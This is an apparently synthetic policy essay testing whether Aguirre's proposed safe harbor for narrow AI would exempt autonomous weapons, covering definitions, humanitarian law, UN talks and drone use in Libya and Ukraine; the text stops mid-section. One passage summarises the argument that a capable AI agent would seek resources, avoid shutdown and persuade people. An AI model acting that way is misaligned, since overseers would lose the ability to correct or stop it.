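# Autonomous Weapons as a Test of Whether Narrow AI Should Be Permitted

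## What are autonomous weapons, and what is a safe harbor for narrow AI?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade as lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The best-known example, or at least candidate, is a gun that protects warships by shooting down incoming missiles on its own.

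A safe harbor is a rule that exempts anyone who meets its conditions from a ban, liability or heavy licensing. Some writers on AI policy want tight control of the most powerful AI along with a safe harbor for narrow AI, which means systems that are competent in only one task or domain, however skilled they are at it. By this definition, a system that finds tumours in X-rays and a system that finds tanks are both narrow.

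### What makes a weapon autonomous

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ by a word or two. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) quotes a US Department of Defense directive that covers any system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same wording. The expert group at the UN talks puts "identify" before "select", and delegates argued at length in 2025 over whether to include the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The wording matters because, if a weapon must perform every listed function by itself to count as autonomous, each added function can exclude some weapons from the definition.

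Engaging a target means directing force at a person or an object. Selecting a target is harder to define, and Sari finds no authoritative account of what it involves. The usual assumption is that, before launch, people choose a category of target and load a target profile, which is the sensor pattern the weapon will treat as a target, such as the signal of a certain type of radar or the outline of a tank. They then mark out an area and activate the weapon. Its sensors scan the area, its software compares what they detect with the profile, and the weapon attacks a match. Because people choose the category and the machine chooses the particular target on this account, Sari considers target selection a shared task even in a truly autonomous weapon. He would prefer definitions that specify who does what to definitions that list verbs such as "select" and "engage". As Anews' *Why is the world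 struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who operates the weapon may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where.

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, drew a similar line on 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, he said the distinction depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system counts as autonomous if people name a category of target and the system selects which objects within it to attack. It does not if the people planning the attack have chosen the target themselves, or a specific group of targets such as one particular formation.

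Plenty of military equipment that looks similar therefore falls outside the definition. The pilot of a remotely operated drone can make every decision about targets and force, however far away the drone is. Mines and booby-traps kill without an operator, but they only react to whoever disturbs them, and older rules govern them. AI that only advises people is also excluded. According to press accounts that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora system cross-references phone, imagery and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. The US military's Project Maven classifies objects in video and satellite images. Neither applies force, and a person makes at least one decision between the output and the strike, although Sari grants that this decision is sometimes only a confirmation.

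An autonomous weapon does not need AI. It can select targets by comparing a signal with a stored list, so a law that applies only to AI could miss some autonomous weapons.

### Five example systems

Five examples cover most of what people argue about.

- A ship-defence gun in automatic mode. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980 and since adopted by more than twenty other states, searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it hit, all without input from an operator.
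- An anti-radar loitering munition. This is a flying warhead that stays over an area until it detects a radar. Israel's Harpy compares each emission with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match.
- A terminal-guidance drone. An operator chooses the target, and software steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack.
- A person-seeking drone. It searches an area for people and attacks those who fit its profile, and nobody approves the individual strike.
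- A weapon run by a general-purpose model. This one is hypothetical. A model of the kind that can write code and hold a conversation receives a mission in ordinary language, interprets what the cameras show, and works out what to attack and how.

Loitering munitions are the clearest case of weapons that select their own targets. Sari says that one of them, the Harpy, genuinely selects its targets, unlike the American HARM missile when a crew fires it at a radar they have already identified. Both weapons home on radar emissions, but in that case the crew has chosen the HARM's target, and the missile's seeker only improves its aim.

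By the same reasoning, the person-seeking drone selects its targets, because its operator has specified only a category and an area. Whether drones have actually done this is disputed. A UN panel described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that reportedly attacked retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari argues that the panel's account, even if accurate, does not establish that the drones carried out the whole targeting process on board.

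The weapon run by a general-purpose model would go furthest of the five, because it might choose the type of target as well as the specific target. Sari doubts that any deployed weapon can run the full process for now, because its computing power and data links are limited.

Opinions differ on whether the ship-defence gun is autonomous. In 2018 the United Kingdom took the view that systems like the Phalanx detect targets from parameters that a controller specifies but cannot both detect and select a target by their own reasoning. By that test the Harpy would not be autonomous either, since it only compares what it detects with a library, and hardly any weapon in service would qualify. On in den Bosch's reading the gun looks autonomous, because the crew accepts a class of fast incoming objects and the gun selects which of them to shoot.

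Most participants in the UN talks would exclude the terminal-guidance drone from the definition because a person picked the target. But one delegate, in a United Nations transcript, refers to colleagues who feared that leaving out "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from their operator after launch, would make the definition too narrow. Sari argues that a weapon has started to select targets if the operator widens its settings so that it may attack any member of a class within a search area. The same drone could therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on its software.

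### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The case for leaving narrow AI alone starts from a view of where the danger in AI lies. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can have a lot of one and little of the others. Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor capable; and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is capable but narrow and very controllable.

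Aguirre fears AI that combines all three at or above the level of the best humans. He argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, and that a machine that had it could replace workers, where software now only assists them. At still higher levels, it could replace companies or whole nations. He expects the race to build such machines to concentrate power in a few firms and set states against one another, and he thinks many of the risks would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. He considers loss of control the worst risk. Such a system would have goals and abilities beyond ours, and he doubts that anyone can control what they neither understand nor predict. AI that lacks the triple combination still carries risks, but he thinks societies can govern them, as they govern those of other powerful technologies, if its makers engineer it to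 be controllable.

Autonomous weapons challenge that last step. The ship-defence gun acts with great independence but has no breadth. People worry that it will shoot the wrong thing, not that it will supplant a government. Aguirre does assign higher risk to such in-between systems when they combine two of the three properties, and he expects that they "will require major efforts to manage".

Aguirre proposes caps on computing power, tiers of regulation, and new liability rules, which include the safe harbor. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every care, whereas ordinary fault-based rules make it pay only if it was careless. Aguirre wants strict liability for developers of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Safe harbors from that liability would encourage them to build more limited and controllable systems instead.

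A safe harbor works well only if its condition is a good guide to the harms that matter. Suppose a law made dam owners pay for flood damage, whether or not they had been careful, but exempted the owners of low dams. A dam's height is a fair guide to how much water it could release but not to what the water contains, so the owner of a low dam holding mining waste would be exempt even if it leaked poison into the town. Lack of generality could be a similar condition for AI, because it could help predict whether a system might supplant its makers but not whether it will kill the wrong people.

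### The law that already governs weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that states agree on this but disagree about how the law applies and whether it needs new instruments. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), placed the legal duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

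Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. While the soldiers are on board, the bus can be a lawful target. If a weapon with the bus in its target profile strikes after the soldiers have left, it hits a civilian vehicle. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning inherently military objects such as tanks and warships. It also finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not endanger civilians, or wounded or surrendering fighters, whom the law also protects.

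Proportionality forbids an attack that commanders expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The loitering munition might correctly identify an enemy radar, which is a military objective, on the roof of an occupied apartment block. The strike may still be illegal because of the families underneath, and the radar's signal carries no information about them.

Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. The officer who launches the same loitering munition knows what type of radar it will attack but not which radar. On Sari's account, the ICRC's position suggests that the officer must finish verifying before launch. Sari argues that this cannot work because the duty applies to the actual object the weapon strikes, which nobody has identified at launch. The same problem affects proportionality,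 since an officer who does not know which radar the munition will hit cannot know who lives beneath it.

Most autonomous weapons so far have not involved the hardest versions of these cases. They attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision, although ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that these limits are loosening.

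States have tried to agree on specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and it has 128 parties (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). States first gave the talks a mandate in 2013 and created an expert group in 2016, which has met every year since (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

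The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block the others. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that have used the rule to obstruct progress. The rule also has a benefit, since countries that make these weapons have at least acquiesced to whatever the CCW adopts. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, was ready to accept the expert group's text in September 2026, on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

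That text, a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument, follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a conference of the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

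The law on autonomous weapons is therefore unfinished while some people are proposing AI laws that would leave narrow systems unrestricted. If a law restricts only AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once, is a machine exempt if all it can do is pick out people and kill them? If so, should the AI law leave weapons to weapons law, adopt the two-tier rule as a condition of its own, or set a stricter limit?

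## Would a permission for narrow AI cover autonomous weapons?

If the permission follows Aguirre's proposal, it would cover most autonomous weapons. Four of the five example systems lack generality, which would be enough to exempt their makers from the strict liability he wants for the most dangerous AI. Whether this is a flaw depends on what "autonomy" and "permission" mean in the proposal, and on whether a rule against loss of control should also prevent other harms.

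### What Aguirre would ban and what he would spare

Aguirre separates developments that governments must prohibit from systems they must manage. The prohibition is mainly against a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the combined abilities of human experts. He wants prohibitions to be crisp and easy to verify, so this one limits computing power and requires no judgement about what a system is like. In a footnote he adds that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous AI, such as systems that replicate themselves, escape confinement or improve themselves without human help. His examples do not include autonomous weapons, though he leaves the list open.

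Below that limit, the rules on liability and regulation depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strict liability for systems that are strong in all three would also be joint and several, so every responsible company would owe the damages and they would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre hopes that companies facing this liability will not build such a system until they can make it safe and controllable.

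In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, he lists five safe harbors from this regime. A developer needs only one of them:

- The system is small, because its training and operation use less computing power than a threshold at least ten times lower than the ban's limits.
- It is weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
- It is narrow, meaning that it has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, for which its makers specifically designed and trained it.
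- It is passive, meaning that it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- Its makers can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, either by proof or by a risk analysis that shows negligible expected harm.

A safe harbor replaces enhanced liability with ordinary fault-based liability. To claim one, a developer submits a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, to an agency or an accredited auditor. For a small system, credible estimates of computing power are enough. As Aguirre describes it, a developer who claims that a system is narrow has to show only that it is narrow, not that it is harmless. His example of a narrow, autonomous system is the self-driving car, which would still be heavily regulated but would not face the enhanced liability.

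The regulatory part of the proposal counts how many of the three properties are strong.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
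| Three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A stronger safety case, which must also cover controllability, a kill-switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |

A narrow weapon would therefore be exempt from the liability rules, since lacking one of the properties is enough. But if it is strong in autonomy and intelligence, it would still fall in the regulatory tier for two strong properties. Aguirre wants the liability rules first because legislators can pass them without detailed standards. He suggests that once regulation arrives, complying with it could become the safe harbor, and the exemptions for narrow, weak or passive systems could become lighter regulation.

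### What Aguirre says about weapons

Aguirre mentions weapons several times but proposes no rule for autonomous ones. He worries that advanced AI could help terrorists and rogue states do harm with biological, chemical, cyber or autonomous weapons, and that it could feed an arms race in AI-powered weapons and command systems. He doubts that the usual kinds of regulation would stop governments from using powerful AI in weapons. He also writes that if AI is going into weapons, it must be trustworthy and secure, which he thinks current AI is not.

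He comes closest to a rule in a remark about automation in the wrong places, where he writes that even AI well short of the triple combination is likely to violate moral or legal norms in some uses, such as life-and-death decisions and judicial matters. He thinks societies must deal with these by "applying and extending our current legal frameworks". Autonomous weapons clearly involve life-and-death decisions, although he does not name them there, so he appears to want weapons law to govern them. But he also criticises the European Union's AI Act for its limited reach, including its exemption for military AI.

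His ideal of "Tool AI" is more demanding than the safe harbor. People keep the important decisions, and where a system acts alone, its makers guarantee limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a probability and a reason to believe it. The maker of an anti-radar munition could perhaps say how often it mistakes one signal for another, but it would be much harder to say how often it will hit a radar with families living beneath it, since that depends on where the enemy puts its radars. But a developer can claim that a system is narrow without meeting the Tool AI standard.

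Other proposals leave a similar opening. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) came out a month before Aguirre's essay and uses the same count of strong properties, so it is hardly independent of it. Its requirements are stricter, since a system with one strong property needs a safety audit by national authorities and a system with two needs a quantified bound on the risk of major harm. It has no rule for weapons, and it aims to spare "relatively low-risk/narrow systems" from onerous requirements, which treats narrowness as a sign of low risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances in AI capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Using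 existing image recognition to build a drone that hunts people would not advance AI much, so the halt would probably not cover it, though few people would call the drone a safe application.

### Scoring the five example systems

In the appendixes, Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if people can easily make it do so. He counts self-driving cars and trading bots, but not image classifiers. His definition of strong generality requires a wide scope, success at tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets it, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not. He defines strong intelligence as matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, which a general model must do across a broad range of tasks.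 AlphaFold meets this definition, but GPT-4 does not.

The ship-defence gun is strongly autonomous because it searches for targets, fires and checks the result without an operator. It has no generality, and its intelligence is harder to score. Under a literal reading of the definition, its intelligence is strong, like AlphaFold's, because no human gunner could track an incoming missile and compute an aim in the seconds available. But Aguirre describes intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, and one could say that aiming quickly is closer to a reflex.

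The anti-radar loitering munition scores much the same. It searches for radars, compares their signals with a stored list and attacks matches without human help, and it does nothing else. It probably recognises the listed radars about as well as a specialist would, but it does so by looking them up, so it is not clear that this counts as intelligence either.

The terminal-guidance drone is narrow, and it is weak in autonomy as long as an operator picks the target. Aguirre counts drone racing among the tasks at which AI already beats people, so a good steering program may be strong in intelligence. Sari observes that an operator can make such a drone select targets by widening its settings. Under the condition about what people can easily make a system do, that would make the drone strongly autonomous, and its developer could not claim that it is passive "even under modest modification".

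The person-seeking drone is strong in autonomy and weak in generality, but its score for intelligence depends on the task. Software can be very good at finding human shapes in a picture and bad at telling whether a man with a rifle is surrendering. Aguirre's two definitions are based on different tasks. The regulatory tiers are based on what a system does best, which for this drone is finding people, so it could count as strong in intelligence. The safe harbor for weak systems is based on what a system is intended to do, which is attacking enemy fighters, so the same drone could count as weak.

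The weapon run by a general-purpose model is strong in autonomy and generality. Its intelligence depends on the model. Aguirre counts OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, so a weapon run by a model at that level would be strong in all three.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Passes if it must lack only generality? | Passes if it must be weak in two properties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
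| Ship-defence gun | Strong | Weak | Strong at its one task | Yes | No, unless fast aiming does not count as intelligence |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Strong | Weak | Probably strong at its one task | Yes | No, unless looking up signals does not count |
| Terminal-guidance drone | Weak, but strong if easy to modify | Weak | Possibly strong | Yes | Yes, unless it is both easy to modify and strong in intelligence |
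| Person-seeking drone | Strong | Weak | Strong at finding people, weak at judging whom it may attack | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Weapon run by a general-purpose model | Strong | Strong | Depends on the model | No | No |

If a system must lack only generality, four of the five clearly pass. Requiring weakness in two properties excludes more of them, but not according to how dangerous they are to civilians. Read literally, the definitions exclude the gun that shoots at missiles over the sea but allow the drone that seeks out people, provided it performs poorly enough.

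Requiring less of weaker systems gets things backwards for weapons. A less capable system is easier to stop if it escapes human control, but a less capable weapon can also hit the wrong people. Suppose a company sells two person-seeking drones, one that tells fighters from farmers as well as an experienced soldier and one that often confuses them. The better drone is strong in two properties and needs an approved safety case. The maker of the worse drone could argue that it is strong only in autonomy, which would mean looser requirements, and could claim the safe harbors for both weak and narrow systems.

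The requirements for systems with two strong properties also fit weapons badly. The safety case has to show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, but weapons are meant to cause major harm, so regulators would first have to decide which people's harm counts. Aguirre also wants national authorities to approve a system in every country where people can use it. Read literally, this would require an enemy country's approval for a munition that flies into its territory.

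These rules might not apply to the gun or the munition at all, because Aguirre defines AI as a system that learns from data or experience to perform tasks without explicit instructions. A weapon that only looks up signals in a stored library may not meet that definition, in which case its maker would need no safe harbor.

### Acting alone and having goals of one's own

A defender of the criterion could reply that most of these weapons aren't autonomous in the sense that worries Aguirre. He sometimes uses the word to mean acting without human intervention, as when he describes a spectrum from passive tools to agents that need little outside input or oversight. At other times he includes self-direction, which he describes as developing and pursuing one's own goals. He lists self-direction among the capabilities that autonomous, general agents would need, and his fears about control depend heavily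 on machines having goals. He argues that a highly competent agent with almost any goal would try to gain resources, avoid shutdown and persuade people of its views, because doing so would help it achieve that goal.

A loitering munition selects a particular radar only to serve a goal that somebody else chose, and it cannot form a different one. Aguirre distinguishes obedient AI, which does what its user wants, from sovereign AI, which mainly follows its own goals. He sees a tension in an agent being both autonomous and obedient, because autonomy and sovereignty tend to go together. The munition can be both autonomous and obedient because it is capable of so little.

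This reply is right about loss of control, but it makes the permission wider. If autonomy requires self-direction, the munition is weak in both autonomy and generality, so it passes even the test that requires weakness in two properties. The ship-defence gun and the person-seeking drone pass for the same reason. The reply also fits poorly with Aguirre's scoring, because his appendixes count self-driving cars as strongly autonomous, although a car does not choose its destination.

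More importantly, a weapon can endanger bystanders even if it doesn't choose its own goals. A guard dog trained to attack anyone who climbs a fence will bite a child who climbs over to fetch a ball, because nobody checks who the climber is before the dog attacks. Similarly, a fixed target profile makes a weapon's aims predictable, but it doesn't ensure that a person reviews each match before the weapon strikes.

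### Exempt from one rule, or allowed

A weapon that qualifies for a safe harbor is exempt from strict liability but remains subject to every other law. Aguirre clearly means the exemption in this limited sense. Under his proposal, developers of narrow systems are still liable for carelessness and self-driving cars keep their existing regulation. He also writes that his measures are "far from all that will be necessary" to govern advanced AI. Anyone who says that he would allow killer drones is mistaking an exemption from one rule for approval, perhaps because of the word "permitted".

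I think this reply defeats the simplest version of the counterexample, but I still worry about how much the other rules do. The self-driving car is an easy example because detailed road-safety regulation already covers it. The specific rules for autonomous weapons are still unfinished, so an AI law that leaves weapons to weapons law removes one of the few new constraints available. The EU's AI Act has a military exemption of this kind, which Aguirre himself counts as a shortcoming.

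The limited exemption could also grow. Aguirre suggests that safe harbors could later become lighter regulation. Narrowness would then justify less oversight in general, not just exemption from one harsh kind of liability. That may be sensible for a program that predicts protein shapes. But a person-seeking drone would get less oversight because it can't do unrelated tasks, which has nothing to do with why people want to oversee it.

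Aguirre notes that the rules are meant for those who create, provide or host AI models, not for end users. An army that buys a drone and launches it over a town is an end user. So even without a safe harbor, his liability regime would mostly affect the arms maker, and the law of armed conflict would still govern the officer's decision to launch.

### A rule against loss of control

Even if nothing else restricted autonomous weapons, one could argue that permitting them is not a flaw in Aguirre's criterion. Aguirre writes that his measures aim to close the gate to "intelligence runaway" and to redirect AI development. Generality is a sensible test for that purpose, since a ship-defence gun is not going to replace humans. On this view, the counterexample shows only that the world needs more than one rule, which Aguirre already accepts.

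I find this mostly convincing for the liability rule, but less so for the regulatory tiers, which cover more than runaway. Aguirre describes the tiers as a system for large-scale acute risks, and they require developers to limit the risk of major harm of any kind. The Future of Life Institute defends its version by arguing that products with more potential for harm should face higher standards, and says nobody would want to test nuclear reactors in the same category as sandwiches. But counting strong properties can put very different products in one category. A skilled trading bot and a skilled drone that seeks out people would get the same score, because both are strong in autonomy and intelligence and weak in generality.

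Aguirre sees the problem in one case. He writes in a footnote that some especially risky uses should trigger more scrutiny, and that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". That system has only one strong property, so he is moving it up because of what people could do with it. If use can override the number of strong properties for a system that only gives advice, it is hard to see why it could not do so for a system that acts alone and is built to kill. One might answer that a virology system could contribute to a pandemic while a drone kills a few people at a time. Whether weapons without generality can do harm on a comparable scale is a separate question, but either way, Aguirre concedes that narrowness is not always a good guide to risk.

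Narrowness is also less reassuring in weapons than in most products. Aguirre explains that narrow AI has a predictable scope and predictable behaviour but can produce unpredictable results. His example is a chess program, which may make a move that no human would foresee but will never do anything except play chess. That is safe enough for chess, because a surprising move hurts nobody. An anti-radar munition is just as predictable in that it will only attack radars, but its results also depend on which radar it hits and what is nearby, and these determine whether the strike kills civilians. Narrowness limits the kind of thing a system does, but much of the law of armed conflict concerns the circumstances of the particular case.

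A final reason for caution is that narrow weapons may be relevant to loss of control. Aguirre blames much of the danger on competition that pushes people to hand decisions to machines. One of his examples is a commander who feels unable to compete without AI-enhanced command and control because an adversary has it. Narrow weapons that fight faster than people can follow might add to that pressure, even if none of them could ever run away. This is speculative, and I wouldn't put much weight on it, but it suggests some reason to consider narrow weapons even under a criterion designed only to prevent runaway.

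### When a general-purpose model runs the weapon

The criterion does apply to a weapon run by a general-purpose model. Suppose an army loads such a model onto a drone, and an officer tells it to stop supplies reaching a certain bridge. The model must decide for itself what counts as supplies, whether a lorry carries ammunition or flour, and how to attack. Its makers never trained it for this particular mission, so it is not narrow by Aguirre's definition. It also acts alone, so it is not passive. If the model performs at expert level, the weapon has all three strong properties and its developer faces strict liability.

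Software that limits the model to three commands (search, attack and return) should not make the weapon narrow, though its developer might argue that it does. The model still uses everything it has learned to interpret an open-ended order, and an officer could give it a quite different mission the next day. Aguirre also thinks regulators should assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model.

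A small system derived from a general model is a harder case. Through distillation, engineers can use a large model to train a small one that only labels vehicles as tanks or not tanks. The small model is narrow, whatever its origin. Aguirre counts the computing power that went into the large model toward its total, so the small model's developer might not qualify for the safe harbor for small systems. But a developer needs only one safe harbor, and the one for narrow systems would still be available.

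A weapon that loses the safe harbor for narrow systems could still qualify for the one for weak systems if it runs on a mediocre general model. Aguirre says that a general, autonomous system of limited ability, such as a modest personal assistant, should face lower liability, and he does not count GPT-4 as strong in intelligence. The weapon might also qualify as small. The threshold for that must be at least ten times lower than the proposed cap of 10²⁷ training operations, so it could be as high as 10²⁶, and Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A drone running on a model like GPT-4 could therefore interpret its own orders, choose its own targets and still escape strict liability on either ground. Legislators could remove the second ground by setting a lower threshold, but the exemption for weak systems is part of the proposal's design.

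The harsh rules, where they do apply, were clearly written with civilian products in mind. Strict liability for any harm a system does would make the developer pay for an enemy tank that the weapon was built to destroy. A compulsory kill-switch is also a problem, because one reason to make a weapon autonomous is to keep it working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a switch that depends on the link would fail at the same moment. An AI law meant to cover such weapons would need to say which harms are unlawful, and would then be borrowing from the law of armed conflict.

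The criterion may even discourage arms makers from building more discriminating weapons. Aguirre observes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive safely. The same is probably true of telling a surrendering soldier from one who is reaching for a weapon, or an ambulance from a lorry with a red cross painted on it. A drone that attacks any warm, upright shape of the right size would easily qualify as narrow. One that could make these distinctions well would need broader understanding, so its maker would find it harder to claim that it is narrow.

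## How autonomous, narrow and fast are the weapons in use?

As far as published accounts show, the weapons now in use are narrow, and some react faster than any person could. It is harder to establish how many are autonomous. Ship defences have fired on their own for decades. In Ukraine, most drones that use AI attack targets a person has picked. A few have probably picked their own, but the evidence comes mainly from wreckage, one newspaper investigation and a drone-maker's account of his own product.

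### Ship and missile defences

The ship-defence gun is the best understood of the five example systems, and governments disagree only about how to classify it. The case for automating it is that a crew has too little time to respond, as a rough calculation shows.

Because the Earth is curved, a ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. A common rule of thumb puts the distance at which this happens, in kilometres, at about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea would first detect a missile flying at 5 metres about 28 kilometres away. The table gives the time left before such a missile hits the ship. The speeds and ranges are illustrative round numbers and don't describe any real missile.

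| Assumed speed | Time left at 28 km | Time left at 10 km | Time left at 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound | 93 seconds | 33 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound | 28 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |

The crew would have less time than this, since the radar may not detect the missile at once and the gun has to destroy it some way from the ship. Suppose an officer needs ten seconds to look at the screen, decide that the object is hostile and give an order. That is manageable for one slow missile at the horizon. For the fast missile it takes more than a third of the time, and if several arrive together the officer cannot consider each one. Nobody could approve individual shots in the last two kilometres, so people can decide only whether to switch on the automatic mode and when to switch it off.

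Slow targets can also overwhelm a crew if there are enough of them. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That is roughly 170 drones a day, and the defenders must find and stop each one.

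### Anti-radar munitions and the Libyan case

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, listed one Harpy among the weapons that reached the forces of the UN-recognised government in 2020. The Harpy is an anti-radar munition that Sari thinks genuinely selects targets. The listing is not evidence that anyone fired it.

The same panel made the best-known claim about autonomous killing. It wrote that retreating troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the government's opponent, were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link.

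The wording doesn't establish that a robot killed people autonomously, though many readers took it that way. The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon struck the troops, and "remotely engaged" would be an odd description of an attack with no operator. The remark about data links describes what the weapons could do, and the panel's account of the retreat doesn't identify any particular attack by a Kargu-2.

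According to a press analysis that the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" as a result of the drones. But in the panel's text, the sentence about casualties follows one about Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a commentary from the US military academy at West Point, also notes that the panel does not say for certain that the drones killed anyone.

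STM, the drone's Turkish manufacturer, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The press analysis in the ICRC casebook describes a drone that a person can fly by hand or that can steer itself by machine vision. If so, whether the attack was autonomous depends on which mode its operators chose and whether they had already picked a target. The Libyan case is best treated as a possible autonomous attack, with no confirmed deaths.

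### Guidance for the last stretch of an attack

Terminal guidance has a much better record. Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She describes how a pilot flies a small drone to the area by video link, finds a target and confirms it. The pilot then locks the software onto the target, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the link. One of the most widely used systems can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

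In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), a weapons scholar describes a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025 and finished the attack by itself, hitting what was probably a Russian tank. The drone was not an autonomous weapon by most definitions, because the operator had selected the tank.

Bondar reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She describes this as making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but her figures imply 3.5 to 8 times. The figures fit better with her finding that a unit now needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit if each has a 12 percent chance of success, and between one and two if each has a 75 percent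 chance.

These numbers are uncertain because they come from people in the Ukrainian military and in companies, some of which sell the technology, and not from controlled trials. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, which helps, but they might all be repeating the same estimate. The comparison also depends on the pilot. Bondar reports that small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, the software succeeds perhaps one and a half to three times as often. Success also means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a drone can count as successful when it disables a tank without destroying it.

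Target recognition is a separate function that matters more for autonomy. Software finds and labels objects in the video, which can help a pilot choose a target or, in principle, replace the pilot's choice. Bondar writes that it has extended the range at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. These labels are useful but coarse, since a correctly labelled minivan may carry soldiers or a family.

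When Bondar did her research, Ukrainian forces mostly used the technology for basic recognition and tracking, and people still decided whether to engage a target. They began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million that Ukraine built that year. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The newspaper gives no starting number, so these may still be a small share of all strikes. The ministry also says that a human decides whether to use the technology.

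### Drones that may have picked their own targets

As Sari's point about widened settings suggests, a weapon with terminal guidance needs little technical change to become autonomous. Reports that someone has made this change in Ukraine vary a lot in quality.

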